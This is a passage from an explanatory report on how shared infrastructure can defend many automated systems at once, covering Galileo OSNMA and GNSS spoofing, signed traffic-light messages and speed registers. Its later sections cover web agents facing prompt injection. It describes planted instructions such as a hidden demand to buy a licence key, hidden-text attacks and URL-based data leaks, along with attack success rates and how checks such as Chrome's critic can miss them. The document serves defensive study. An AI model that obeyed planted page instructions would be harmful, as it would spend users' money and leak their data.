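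Agents built on different models can also share blind spots. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that assess a piece of work over several rounds and see one another's comments. Teams that wrote code produced fewer security flaws overall, but certain flaws became more common because all the reviewers missed them. Using models from different families did not solve this, since they often had the same blind spots. In simulated hiring, one biased agent influenced the others, and the bias remained after the researchers removed that agent. The hiring result has little bearing on fleets, because separate users do not influence one another in this way. The shared blind spots are more relevant, because they do not depend on whether the agents communicate.

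Agents that run the same model can still differ in useful ways. Schneier noted that copies of the same computer software differ in their surroundings, and the same is true of agents. In one test in *CounterSteer*, replayed attacks succeeded 25% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the agent's instructions included two simple warnings against following outside text. Either warning alone did nearly as well as both. Two companies that use the same model can therefore have quite different risks. But if most companies copy the same standard instructions, this source of variety disappears too.

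A second system can also check the first instead of working beside it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) proposes that the process that suggests an action should never be the only one to approve and audit it. The paper argues for this without measurements, but the same hypothetical rates show when it would work. Suppose the weak model had to approve everything the strong one proposed, and an attack had to fool both. If the models failed independently, the attack's success rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.04%. If their failures were nested, it would stay at 0.5%, because every attack that fooled the strong model would also fool the weak one. A checker that does not read the text, such as a fixed spending limit, cannot be fooled by it.

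## Protecting signs, signals and satellite navigation at the source

The provider of a shared cue can protect every system that reads it, whatever model each one runs. An *infrastructure-level defence* is placed in the road, the signal, the search index, the browser or the law, so that it covers every system that relies on it. Satellite navigation is the best-documented example, because people have falsified its signals on a large scale and one provider has since added a digital signature. Ships, aircraft, drones and many self-driving cars use these signals.

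### Interference with aircraft and ships

A navigation receiver calculates its position from the signals of several satellites, such as those of the American GPS or European Galileo system. In *jamming*, a transmitter drowns out the signals and the receiver loses its position. In *spoofing*, a transmitter imitates the signals and the receiver calculates a false position or time. One transmitter can affect every receiver in range, regardless of the receiver's manufacturer.

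*Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), published by the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, reports that interference from Russian territory affected 122,607 flights in six airspace regions around the Baltic between January and April 2025. The share of flights affected rose from about 7.5% in May 2024 to 27.4% in April 2025. The interfering signals were at least ten times as strong as the satellite signals, which are very weak by the time they arrive.

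The worldwide increase in GPS losses has slowed. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airline association IATA, reports 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These counts can miss spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may keep reporting a position, and IATA is still developing a measure for it. IATA also found that receivers often need more than 30 minutes to recover, so the effect can outlast the false signal.

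Pilots report only a small share of satellite navigation interference. According to slides from an ICAO (2026) workshop, their reports amounted to between 2.6% and 8.1% of the interference events that monitoring equipment detected each month from December 2025 to May 2026. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during the approach to an airport, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The same article quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times the reported one, which would mean a reporting rate of 2%, slightly below the workshop's range.

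Interference was still widespread in late 2026. On 25 November, EASA (2026) listed 49 airspace regions as the main ones affected in the previous 30 days. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that a Finnair flight approaching Kuopio in Finland had to climb again that month, then changed runway and landed on time. The source of that month's interference over Stockholm is disputed. A Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia, while an analyst suspected a ship in the Baltic with its tracker off.

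Ships broadcast their positions, which lets researchers look for spoofing from afar. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) examined data from more than 367,000 vessels, collected between late November 2024 and early February 2025. A single ship that seems to jump across land may have faulty equipment, but when many ships in one area seem to move impossibly at the same time, the cause is probably external. The study found 31 areas with persistent anomalies and strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22. One was in the Red Sea, where spoofing had gone on for months before it caused the container ship MSC Antonia to run aground.

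Interference with ships' satellite navigation in the Persian Gulf increased sharply after the war on Iran began in February 2026. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* reports that it affected thousands of vessels within two weeks. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* gives a lower figure of roughly 1,100 ships, perhaps for a shorter period. The interference made some ships appear to be at airports or on top of a nuclear power plant.

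Windward, a maritime data company, estimates in *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* (2026) that jamming affected about 6,700 vessels in the last quarter of 2025 and that there were 978,000 jamming events in the first quarter of 2026. These figures do not show how fast the problem grew, because one vessel can account for many events. The Persian Gulf already accounted for 57% of jamming events in the last quarter of 2025, before the war began, and for 98% in the following quarter.

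### How a receiver checks Galileo's data

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication, or OSNMA, lets a receiver check that navigation data came from Galileo and that nobody changed it on the way. The data tell the receiver where each satellite is and how to correct its clock. The procedure, as the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) and a talk by Fernandez-Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, describe it, has five steps:

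1. The receiver obtains a public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. The European GNSS Service Centre publishes the key with certificates that link it to the European space programme.
2. A satellite broadcasts its data with a 40-bit tag, which Galileo has calculated from the data and a second key that is still secret.
3. After 30 seconds, the satellite discloses the secret key.
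4. The receiver checks that the disclosed key is genuine. All such keys belong to a chain that leads back to a root key, and the root key carries a digital signature that the receiver checks with the public key.
5. The receiver uses the disclosed key to calculate the tag for the data it received earlier. If the result matches the broadcast tag, it accepts the data.

Galileo has room for only 40 bits of authentication data every two seconds, too little to attach a full digital signature to every message. The delay allows it to use short tags instead, because someone who does not yet know the secret key has to guess the tag, with a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of being right, or about one in a trillion.

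Once Galileo has disclosed a key, anyone can use it to produce a valid tag for false data. The receiver must be sure that the data arrived before the disclosure, which requires a reasonably accurate clock. *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (2024) limits the clock error to 30 seconds for ordinary tags and 330 seconds for a slower type. If the error is larger, the check no longer protects against forgery. The receiver cannot take the time from the signals it is trying to verify, so it needs its own clock or a secure connection to a time server.

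Galileo began public tests of the service in November 2021 and declared it operational on 24 July 2025. Older receivers can ignore the tags and work as before, so Galileo could add the service without replacing the equipment of its more than four billion users. But those users gain no protection until their receivers check the tags.

The law requires OSNMA mainly in lorries and buses. Since December 2025, all newly registered ones in the EU have needed a smart tachograph with OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). A tachograph records driving times, and a driver or haulier may have a reason to falsify the vehicle's location. The EU's space agency, EUSPA, lists 27 receiver models with OSNMA, several of them for autonomous vehicles, robots or drones. The list is based on information from manufacturers, and EUSPA does not test the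 products.

### What the signature cannot stop

OSNMA cannot protect against jamming, because a receiver that picks up no satellite signal has nothing to check. At best, the signature lets a receiver reject a false position, which leaves it with no position. This helps a ship, whose crew can use radar and charts once they know the position is unreliable. The benefit to a driverless fleet depends on how the cars respond. If they all stop and ask for help when they lose their position, a jammer could cause a backlog like the one after traffic signals went dark in San Francisco.

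Genuine data do not guarantee a correct position either. A receiver also measures how long each signal took to arrive, and OSNMA does not authenticate that measurement. If someone records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them, the tags are still valid but the arrival times are wrong. A delay of a millionth of a second adds 300 metres to the measured distance. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) mentions several studies of such replay attacks. Fernandez-Hernandez agrees that replay remains possible but argues that unpredictable tags make it harder, and that spoofing becomes very complicated if the receiver also makes other checks.

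A second Galileo service will authenticate the measurement itself. Internal tests began in December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025). Fernandez-Hernandez expects both an initial version of this service and OSNMA coverage of GPS data after 2027. Until then, a receiver that combines GPS and Galileo can verify only part of the information it uses.

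OSNMA also does little to protect the ships and aircraft in the interference figures. The European Union restricts the service to uses that do not affect human safety, unless certified or legally approved systems complement it. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on it alone to keep an aircraft or a driverless car safe.

Aviation instead depends on an independent backup. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will continue for the foreseeable future and would keep ground-based radio beacons and landing systems as that backup. These do not use satellite signals, so satellite spoofing does not affect them. However, some areas have few such installations, which leaves gaps in the backup.

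### Signed messages from traffic lights

Traffic lights can use signatures too. A transmitter at a junction can broadcast the current colour of the lights, the time until each one changes and a map of the lanes each one controls. Each message carries a digital signature, and a certificate specifies what the sender may transmit. The car checks the signature, then confirms that the certificate is still valid and comes from an authority it trusts. These messages give the car a second source of information if a camera misreads a light.

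In the United States, commercial providers issue the certificates under a common system, the Security Credential Management System. In the EU, several authorities can issue them, and the European Commission maintains a list of which ones vehicles should trust. Vehicles also receive certificates for their own messages and change them regularly to make individual cars harder to track.

Neither region is close to full coverage. In August 2024, the US Department of Transportation set a goal of equipping a quarter of the signalised junctions in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028. Most cars on the road cannot receive the messages. Because most junctions do not send them, a car cannot treat a missing message as a sign of tampering, and for now the camera has to remain the main source.

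A signature proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. Suppose a technician installs a junction's lane map with two roads swapped. The transmitter will then broadcast a green light for the road that has a red one, and every car will find the signature valid. Someone who breaks into the controller could cause the same error. A car can reduce this risk by driving on only if the message and its camera both show green. In a power cut, a transmitter without a backup battery would stop working along with the lights.

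### Maps, registers and road markings

An ordinary metal speed-limit sign cannot produce a digital signature, but a car can compare the sign with a record of the limit. Most new cars in Europe already have some of the equipment to do this, because Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 has required intelligent speed assistance in every new car since July 2024. The system warns the driver about exceeding the limit or makes the accelerator push back, and the driver can override it or switch it off.

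The regulation lets a car take speed limits from observed signs, roadside signals or electronic maps, so it does not guarantee that a car compares two sources. A car that relies only on its camera will base its warnings on an altered sign, and one that relies on an old map will miss a new limit even if the sign is visible.

An official register could provide better data than a commercial map because the data comes from the authorities that set speed limits. In Britain, these authorities make traffic regulation orders, the legal documents behind speed limits, parking rules and road closures. Highways News' *Traffic Regulation Orders join the Digital Revolution* explains that these orders have traditionally been on paper. The government's *Digital traffic regulation orders (D-TRO) service* collects them in a standard digital form that anyone can use, and supporting automated vehicles is one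 of its stated purposes.

Authorities in England will have to publish their orders this way once the necessary legislation is in force, according to the Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*. *Open letter calls for certainty on D-TROs* (Moran, 2025) reports that a coalition of transport companies and organisations asked the government for a firm deadline in July 2025, arguing that automated vehicles need the data to operate safely and legally. Some coalition members sell or use such data, so they have an interest in the outcome, but a register with gaps would be of limited use to a car that drives across the whole country.

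Section 93 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers require authorities to provide information about traffic rules so that it can be communicated to automated vehicles. It came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Authorities don't have to provide anything under it until ministers use the power.

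The US takes a different approach to lane markings. The 2023 edition of its national manual on signs and markings has a separate part on automated vehicles, which recommends, for example, lines at least six inches wide on motorways and dark contrast markings on pale road surfaces. These markings should reduce accidental errors from shadows or worn paint, but they do not prove that a line is genuine. A car would need a map of the lanes to detect that a well-painted line is in the wrong place.

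### An altered speed sign and three cars

Suppose someone alters a 30 mph sign so that cameras read it as 60. A car that relies only on a camera will register the wrong limit, and if it sets its speed from the sign, it will accelerate. Its typical stopping distance is 23 metres at 30 mph and 73 metres at 60 mph, according to Britain's Highway Code.

A second car also has a commercial map, and a third has the official register instead. Assume that both follow the lower limit whenever their two sources disagree. The table compares this case with four others:

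| Situation | True limit | Camera only | Camera and map | Camera and register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign altered from 30 to 60 | 30 | **60** | 30 | 30 |
| The same, but the limit was 60 until last week and the map is out of date | 30 | **60** | **60** | 30 |
| Temporary 20 sign that is in neither record | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sign altered from 60 to 30 | 60 | **30** | **30** | **30** |
| Correct 60 sign, but the register says 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 | **30** |

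The lower-limit rule works well against alterations that make cars speed up. If the camera shows a limit that is too high with probability *a* and the record does so independently with probability *b*, the car adopts a limit that is too high with probability *ab*. Only one source has to show a limit that is too low for the car to adopt one, so with the same error probabilities this happens with probability *a* + *b* − *ab*. If each source is wrong 1% of the time in each direction, the car's limit is too high 0.01% of the time and too low about 2% of the time. The rule therefore makes dangerous speeding much rarer but unnecessary slowing more common. For most cars considered individually, that is an improvement, though a slow car on a fast road can also cause a crash.

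The calculation is valid only if the errors are independent. Carmakers can update maps from signs their cars detect. If enough cars read the altered sign as 60, the map may also change to 60, and the check no longer helps. A register that takes its limits from legal orders doesn't have this weakness, because camera readings can't change it.

A disagreement is also weak evidence of tampering by itself. Suppose a map has the wrong limit at 2% of signs and someone has altered one sign in 100,000. Among 100,000 signs, about 2,000 will disagree with the map because the map is wrong, and only one because the sign was altered. Even a register with errors at 0.1% of signs would produce about 100 false alarms for each altered sign. Always trusting the camera over the map would remove the protection. Using the lower limit and reporting the disagreement is safer, because it works without identifying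 which source is wrong.

### Finding and repairing altered signs

Reports from cars could lead to faster repairs. Suppose 50 cars an hour pass the altered sign, one in ten can compare it with a register, and the authority sends someone after three matching reports. The third report will arrive after 36 minutes on average, when about 30 cars have passed. If nobody notices the change until an annual inspection, the sign will stay altered for six months on average, and about 219,000 cars will pass it.

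Road authorities in the US must have a method for keeping signs reflective enough to read at night, such as inspecting them or replacing them at a certain age. These methods aren't meant to detect tampering. An inspector might notice a large sticker, but would probably miss a change that ordinary drivers also miss, and replacing signs by age doesn't involve checking them for alterations.

Aviation already uses vehicles to detect interference in this way. Aircraft broadcast an estimate of how reliable their position is, and EASA looks for areas where several aircraft report poor reliability after reporting good reliability earlier in the same flight. This pattern makes faulty receivers an unlikely cause. The method works well for mapping the previous week or month, but EASA and EUROCONTROL acknowledge that real-time monitoring tools are not yet available. Road authorities would need faster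 reporting than this to stop an altered sign from misleading thousands of cars.

### Laws against tampering

General laws already cover much of what someone might do to a sign. Section 21464 of California's Vehicle Code forbids defacing an official traffic control device or attaching material to it without authority. A prosecutor does not have to show that a car misread the sign. The section also bans devices that interfere with the sequence of traffic signals.

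In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to interfere intentionally with traffic equipment, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The offence dates from 1991, when only people read road signs. In judging whether the danger was obvious, the court must also consider what the defendant knew. Someone who chose a small mark because it misleads cameras could still argue that nobody would see any danger in a mark drivers can ignore, but that defence would be weak.

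Neither provision was written for automated vehicles or mentions them, but both can still apply. Finding the offender is likely to be the harder problem. A mark can remain on a sign long after the person who made it has left, so the authorities may not know what period to ask witnesses about.

Law has been less effective against interference with satellite navigation, where states are among the main offenders. In July 2025, ICAO asked Russia to report within 30 days on what it had done to stop the interference. Russia did not answer, and the interference continued without interruption. In September, ICAO's Council declared an infraction of the international convention on civil aviation. A domestic court can fine a driver who uses a jammer to hide a van's location, but ICAO has no comparable power over a government.

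### When the register or the certificate authority is wrong

A register or certificate authority is itself a shared dependency. An altered sign misleads only the cars that pass it, whereas an error in a national register could mislead every connected car in the country. An attacker who can change the register would not need to touch any signs. Replacing the camera with a register would therefore probably make large failures worse.

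An attack on the register is less serious if cars combine the two sources. Under the lower-limit rule, raising a limit in the register has no effect where the sign still shows the correct one. Lowering limits still works, as the last row of the table shows, and a large fleet could then cause widespread delays. Cars could reduce this risk by keeping a recent copy of the register and ignoring any update that changes an implausible number of limits at once. The operator could also release changes region by region, so an error reaches only some cars before somebody notices it.

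Certificate authorities need similar limits. A certificate can be restricted to a short period, one region and certain messages, so a stolen one for a junction in one city should be useless in another. These limits do not help if the authority itself wrongly issues certificates on a large scale. Its supervisors then have to remove it from the list of trusted authorities, which also cuts off every legitimate transmitter that depends on it.

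A single centre generates the data for Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) and publishes the keys, and the service's status flag applies to all satellites at once. If the flag is set to "Don't use", every receiver must stop using OSNMA to check the navigation data. The European Union can also broadcast an alert with the same effect. Receivers must verify the alert before acting on it, so that an impostor cannot switch off the protection by sending a false one.

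If authentication fails at the centre, the ordinary navigation service continues, so receivers can still work out their position. But the manufacturer has to decide whether a receiver should accept unsigned data during an outage, which exposes it to spoofing again, or reject the data and lose navigation. If every car in a fleet has the same receiver, an outage will expose them all to spoofing or leave them all without navigation at the same moment.

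## Protecting web agents through search, browsers and hosting

A web page reaches an agent through several companies. A host stores the page, a search engine ranks it, a browser or page reader turns it into input for the model, and other services carry out the payment or download that the agent requests. Each company can block an attack at its own stage without knowing which model the agent runs on. In principle, any of them could have stopped the attack that Zscaler found, in which fake software documentation contained a hidden demand to buy a $3 licence key.

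### Removal by the host

A host that deletes a page protects everyone who would have opened it later. Some hosts check material before they publish it. ClawHub, a registry of add-on "skills" for AI agents, blocks releases that it judges malicious, according to Signals Corps, the company Andrews works for. ClawHub started doing this after a malware campaign. A registry can check everything because every release passes through it.

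Ordinary web hosts do not check every page, and planted text can stay up for a year or more. The scan by Khodayari and colleagues does not show how many pages hosts had cleaned up.

Hosts often have little reason to act. Most planted text is in a site's own content, so the person who could delete it usually put it there. A platform where strangers post, such as GitHub, has more reason to act because planted text threatens its customers.

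### Search engines' spam rules

Google's spam policies prohibit attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results. They also ban hidden text meant to manipulate search engines, such as white text on a white background, and *cloaking*, or showing different content to users and search engines. Automated systems and human reviewers enforce the rules, and an offending site may rank lower or not appear in results at all. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google added the explicit reference to AI answers on 15 May 2026 to clarify existing rules.

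Microsoft's search engine, Bing, threatened to demote or delist sites that planted instructions for its language models, according to Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*. In February 2026 Microsoft expanded that short rule into a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation, Search Engine Journal reports. The guidelines also cover *grounding*, in which Bing supplies the web content that an assistant bases its answer on, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026). Yahoo's assistant Scout also uses Bing's grounding service, PPC Land notes. Removing a page from that service may therefore protect a competitor's users as well as Microsoft's.

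Demotion can be very effective, because agents tend to read only the top few results. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents with the same question, a page that fell out of the top five would lose all its readers. But the actual effect is unknown, because the published rules include no figures for how many planted pages the companies have demoted or how long those pages had been in the results.

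Search engines cannot protect an agent that follows a link in an email or a bug report. Their rules are also a poor fit for some planted pages. Google's definition of cloaking compares what users and search engines see, so it does not clearly cover a site that shows both the same content but shows AI agents something else. A hidden instruction to another company's coding agent may have nothing to do with search results. Google might still act against such pages, because it reserves the right to act against spam that its examples do not mention.

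A visible false claim is harder to deal with, because the search engine has to judge whether the page is deceptive. It may do better by ensuring that agents also receive the genuine source, which was enough to protect every model in Zscaler's DeBank test.

### Checking pages and addresses

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two kinds of checks that Google's Chrome browser runs on web pages while an agent is working. Chrome's Safe Browsing service and an on-device AI model check for ordinary scams, and a separate classifier checks every page the agent sees for planted instructions. If the classifier flags content as meant to misdirect the model, Chrome stops the agent from acting on it. Parker acknowledges that the classifier cannot catch everything.

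A shared blocklist lets every browser that uses it block a bad page, but only after somebody has found that page. Automatic detection is quicker but makes more mistakes. If 8 pages in a million contain planted instructions, a classifier that catches all 8 but wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless pages will also raise about 100 false alarms. Only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. That may be acceptable if the browser only pauses the agent, but a list that blocks a website for everyone needs a further check.

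OpenAI also checks addresses, but to prevent data leaks. A planted instruction can lead an agent to open an address that contains the user's private data, which the owner of the receiving site can then read in its logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a safeguard based on an independent index of public web addresses, compiled without access to users' conversations. If the exact address is in the index, the agent may open it automatically. Otherwise the agent has to look for another source or the user sees a warning. Chrome similarly lets its agent open an address that its model wrote only if it is a known public address.

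OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites insufficient because many legitimate sites can redirect visitors elsewhere. Strict lists would also trigger so many warnings that people might click through without reading them.

The check is well suited to stopping a planted page that tries to collect data from many agents at once. Each victim's data would produce a different address, and an address containing private data is unlikely to be in a public index. But as OpenAI points out, the check does not assess a page's content, so a planted page that is easy to find through search will probably be in the index and pass.

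### Removing text that people cannot see

A page reader can remove hidden text before any model receives it. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how much this helps. They built a collection of 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with instructions planted in five kinds of places, and had four older open models answer questions from them. The models had orders not to follow instructions in the pages. The table shows how often they did so anyway:

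| Where the instruction was | No defence | Hidden text removed | Characters standardised | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Text with invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
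| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Removing hidden text cut the average attack success rate by almost half. It did not bring the rate near zero even for hidden page elements, probably in part because about half of the pages in the collection were visible variants. It had no effect on invisible characters, which required a separate step to convert unusual characters to standard ones.

The defences behind the 4.7% in the last column include both cleaning pages and changing the assistant so that it must cite a retrieved passage for every sentence of its answer. Of the failures that remained after the defences, 49% involved visible commands in the body of the page.

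Removing hidden text added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second. When Guo and Wei combined it with standardising characters, the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. They also tested 2,350 real blog, documentation and forum pages, where removing hidden text cut the attack success rate by nearly half, from 22.7% to 12.0%. The reduction was proportionally similar, from 28.9% to 15.8%, when the instructions were adapted to get past the defences.

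Some hidden text is useful. Google's spam policies allow collapsible sections, pop-up explanations and text that helps people who use screen readers. An agent that received only the text visible on the screen would miss an answer in a closed section of a help page. Software that reads pages for an agent can recover some of this text by opening such sections or by passing their contents to the model labeled as hidden.

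None of these cleaning steps helps against false claims in a page's visible text. The false hot dog ranking that fooled several assistants would have passed through all of them unchanged.

### Limits on what a browser agent can do

Browsers have long used a rule called the *same-origin policy* to stop one website from reading another's data. An agent can undermine this rule because it reads one site and then acts on another where the user is logged in. Parker describes two limits that Chrome sets.

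One defense restricts the agent to websites relevant to its task. Chrome's full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. If an advertisement embedded in a page comes from a site on neither list, the model does not receive it. The component that approves sites does not read untrusted web content, so text on a page cannot cause it to add another site. However, the first version had only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act.

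The other limit is a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which must approve each action. It receives a description of the proposed action but not the web page, so text planted on the page cannot reach it directly. Google has since listed the critic among the protections in Chrome's auto browse feature.

The critic should work well when a page prompts a shopping agent to send an email, because that has nothing to do with shopping. It is less useful if a manipulated listing makes the agent choose an overpriced T-shirt, since the user did ask the agent to put a T-shirt in the basket. A payment for a licence key could also look legitimate if the agent believed it needed the key to fix the user's software. Parker doesn't report how often the critic blocks harmful actions or approves them by mistake.

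*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* compared seven browsers with built-in agents and found a wide variety of designs, with different levels of protection. In the least restrictive ones, a successful prompt injection could let a malicious site steal content from another site or act there in the user's name. The researchers demonstrated a complete attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and found that several others met the preconditions for one.

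### Confirmation before payments and downloads

Even if a false page misleads an agent, its user can still refuse a payment. Chrome asks for permission before its agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or uses a saved password. The check for sensitive sites uses a fixed list, so planted text cannot change the result. Before a purchase or a message, the agent "will try to pause". This protection is weaker because Chrome first has to recognise that the action is sensitive. OpenAI went further with ChatGPT's cloud browser, which at launch could not complete payments or sign in to websites.

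Microsoft (2025) likewise combines requests for the user's consent with fixed rules that block known ways of leaking data. A registry such as ClawHub can reject a malicious add-on before any agent tries to install it.

The best available figures come from Anthropic's 2025 tests of its browser agent, in which attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's safeguards and 11.2% with them, according to Andrews. These figures cover a whole set of safeguards, so they do not show how much of the reduction came from asking the user for confirmation.

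People also make mistakes when an agent asks them to confirm an action. In the *DECEPTICON* tests, manipulative page designs worked on people about a third of the time. A request to approve $3 for a licence key may seem reasonable to a programmer who sees the same false error message as the agent. Confirmation is most useful when the request includes facts from a source other than the page, such as who will receive the money and whether the user has paid them before.

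### Signed requests from agents

Websites often want to know whether a visitor is really the agent it appears to be. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a standard for this, known as Web Bot Auth. Their September 2026 draft comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It works as follows:

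1. The company behind an agent publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and names that address.
3. The website fetches the public keys, checks the signature and decides how to respond.

A valid signature proves only that the sender holds one of the keys published at that address, not that the agent is harmless or has permission to do what it asks. The system also has no direct way to revoke a stolen key. The company can delete the key from its list, but a website may continue to accept it until the website's copy of the list expires.

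ChatGPT's cloud browser already signs its requests, and hosting and security companies verify them automatically. Google signs only some of the requests from its user-directed agent, so in *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* it advises sites to keep using older identification methods too.

Signed requests mainly protect websites, but they could help agents after an incident. The host of a planted page could check its logs to see which companies' agents had read the page, then warn those companies.

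The drawback of identifying an agent is that a site can then show it a different page. Meunier and Major list this as a use of their system. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) explains that some sites do not want bots to see commercially sensitive information, such as prices. Such changes are controversial when the bot has not agreed to them. Some people defend a site's right to decide what it shows each audience, while others worry about the lack of transparency.

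Agents would not escape this by refusing to sign, because sites can recognise them in other ways. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) studies how to tell agents apart by the timing of their traffic, details of their connections and their behaviour in the browser. It notes that some sites already serve misleading content to bots they detect. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) also collected such fingerprints by sending AI tools to purpose-built websites. Signatures would make recognition easier and more reliable.

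A company can check whether a site treats its agent differently by comparing the page the agent receives with the one an ordinary browser receives. Andrews recommends auditing important sites this way. Signatures make outside audits harder, because a researcher without the company's private key cannot pose as its agent. The company would have to run the comparison itself or give an auditor a key.

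IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) explores a way to authenticate bots without naming them. This could make it harder for a site to single out one company's fleet, though the site could still treat bots differently from people. The draft is at an early stage and has had little security analysis.

### Signed pages

Web Bot Auth signs requests from agents but not the articles they read. But Meunier and Major recommend that companies sign one kind of content, their lists of keys. The signature covers the web domain and a digest, a short code calculated from the list, so changing the domain or the list invalidates it. A publisher could sign an article in much the same way.

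This would add little when an agent opens a page directly, because an encrypted web connection already confirms which site sent the page and protects it on the way. It would help more when the agent receives a stored copy from a search index or another service, since the agent could check that nobody had altered the text.

A signature would show where a page came from but not whether its content was accurate, as with Galileo's navigation data. The owner of the fake DeBank site could have signed every page with a valid key. On a forum, the site's signature would also cover a comment planted by a stranger.

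### Site owners with legitimate requests

Many site owners plant instructions to protect their work, so a filter that removes all messages to AI systems would silence them. Owners may also plant instructions to be helpful. In its scan of the web, Google classified requests to add context to an AI summary as benign, but noted that such a request could easily become malicious if it added false information. As worded, Google's spam policies do not exempt these requests, so owners cannot be sure which ones count as manipulation.

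A recognised channel would give these owners another way to make requests. Websites already use a file called robots.txt to tell bots which pages to avoid. Bing also recognises page labels, according to Search Engine Journal. The NOARCHIVE label keeps a page's content out of answers from Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, while NOCACHE limits Copilot to the page's address, title and a short extract.

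These labels are safer than ordinary sentences because their vocabulary is fixed. A site can use them to restrict how an assistant uses its content, but not to tell an agent to buy something or recommend a company. If agents reliably obeyed the labels, they could treat orders elsewhere on a page with more suspicion, and scanners would have fewer legitimate messages to sort from attacks.

Files called llms.txt, in which sites describe themselves to AI systems, do not have this advantage because they contain ordinary text. Signals Corps found injection attempts in only two of the 113,457 files it examined, but an agent still has to treat such files as untrusted.

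A channel for stating access rules to AI systems would not satisfy everyone. More than half of the instances of planted text on the web are meant to disrupt the AI system rather than state a clear rule about access. Employers who hide text in application forms to catch AI-written answers depend on the AI not recognising the text as a trap.

Site owners also need agents to follow robots.txt, which states a preference but cannot enforce it. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents follow it when they fetch a page for a user, but that Google's does not, because Google argues that its agent acts for a person and should have the same access. Owners whose requests are ignored may go back to putting hidden text in their pages.

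Khodayari and colleagues therefore call for machine-readable access preferences that sites can enforce. But enforcement would shift power towards site owners. Nottingham reports concerns that sites might block accessibility tools or agents that people want to use, and that requiring every bot to authenticate would make it harder for new companies to launch one.

### Who can act, and the danger of a single filter

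Google has unusually wide reach because it runs a search engine, a browser and an agent. It also has a clear interest in stopping planted pages, which can spoil its AI answers and mislead its agent. When testing Chrome's security, Google gives priority to attacks that could reach many people, such as those delivered through social media posts and advertisements. It also offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of its agent's security boundaries.

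Microsoft can protect users of several assistants through Bing's grounding service. A small company that builds an agent has just as much reason to act but little control over the pages its search supplier returns.

Payment companies can see a pattern that no individual customer can, such as thousands of $3 payments to the same new recipient. But a direct cryptocurrency transfer may not pass through any company that could stop it.

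The more a filter protects, the more depends on it. A page that gets past a filter shared by every agent can reach them all, and a legitimate site that the filter blocks by mistake loses all of them as readers. A hypothetical market with ten AI products shows the tradeoff. Suppose each product's own filter catches 90% of planted pages and a better shared one catches 99%, and assume that all the filters make mistakes independently:

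| Arrangement | Average number of products exposed per page | Pages that reach at least one product | Pages that reach all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate filters | 1 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One shared filter | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| Shared filter followed by separate filters | 0.01 | 0.65% | 1 in a trillion |

The shared filter reduces average exposure by a factor of ten but makes a complete failure far more likely. Keeping the separate filters behind it avoids that problem. Real filters would not be fully independent, because their makers look for many of the same signs, so the advantage of two layers would be smaller than in the table. A company that dropped its own filter because a shared one existed would lose that advantage.

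A second layer does not correct false alarms, because a site that the shared filter blocks never reaches the other layers. Site owners therefore need a way to appeal, which Google offers for at least some of its spam decisions.

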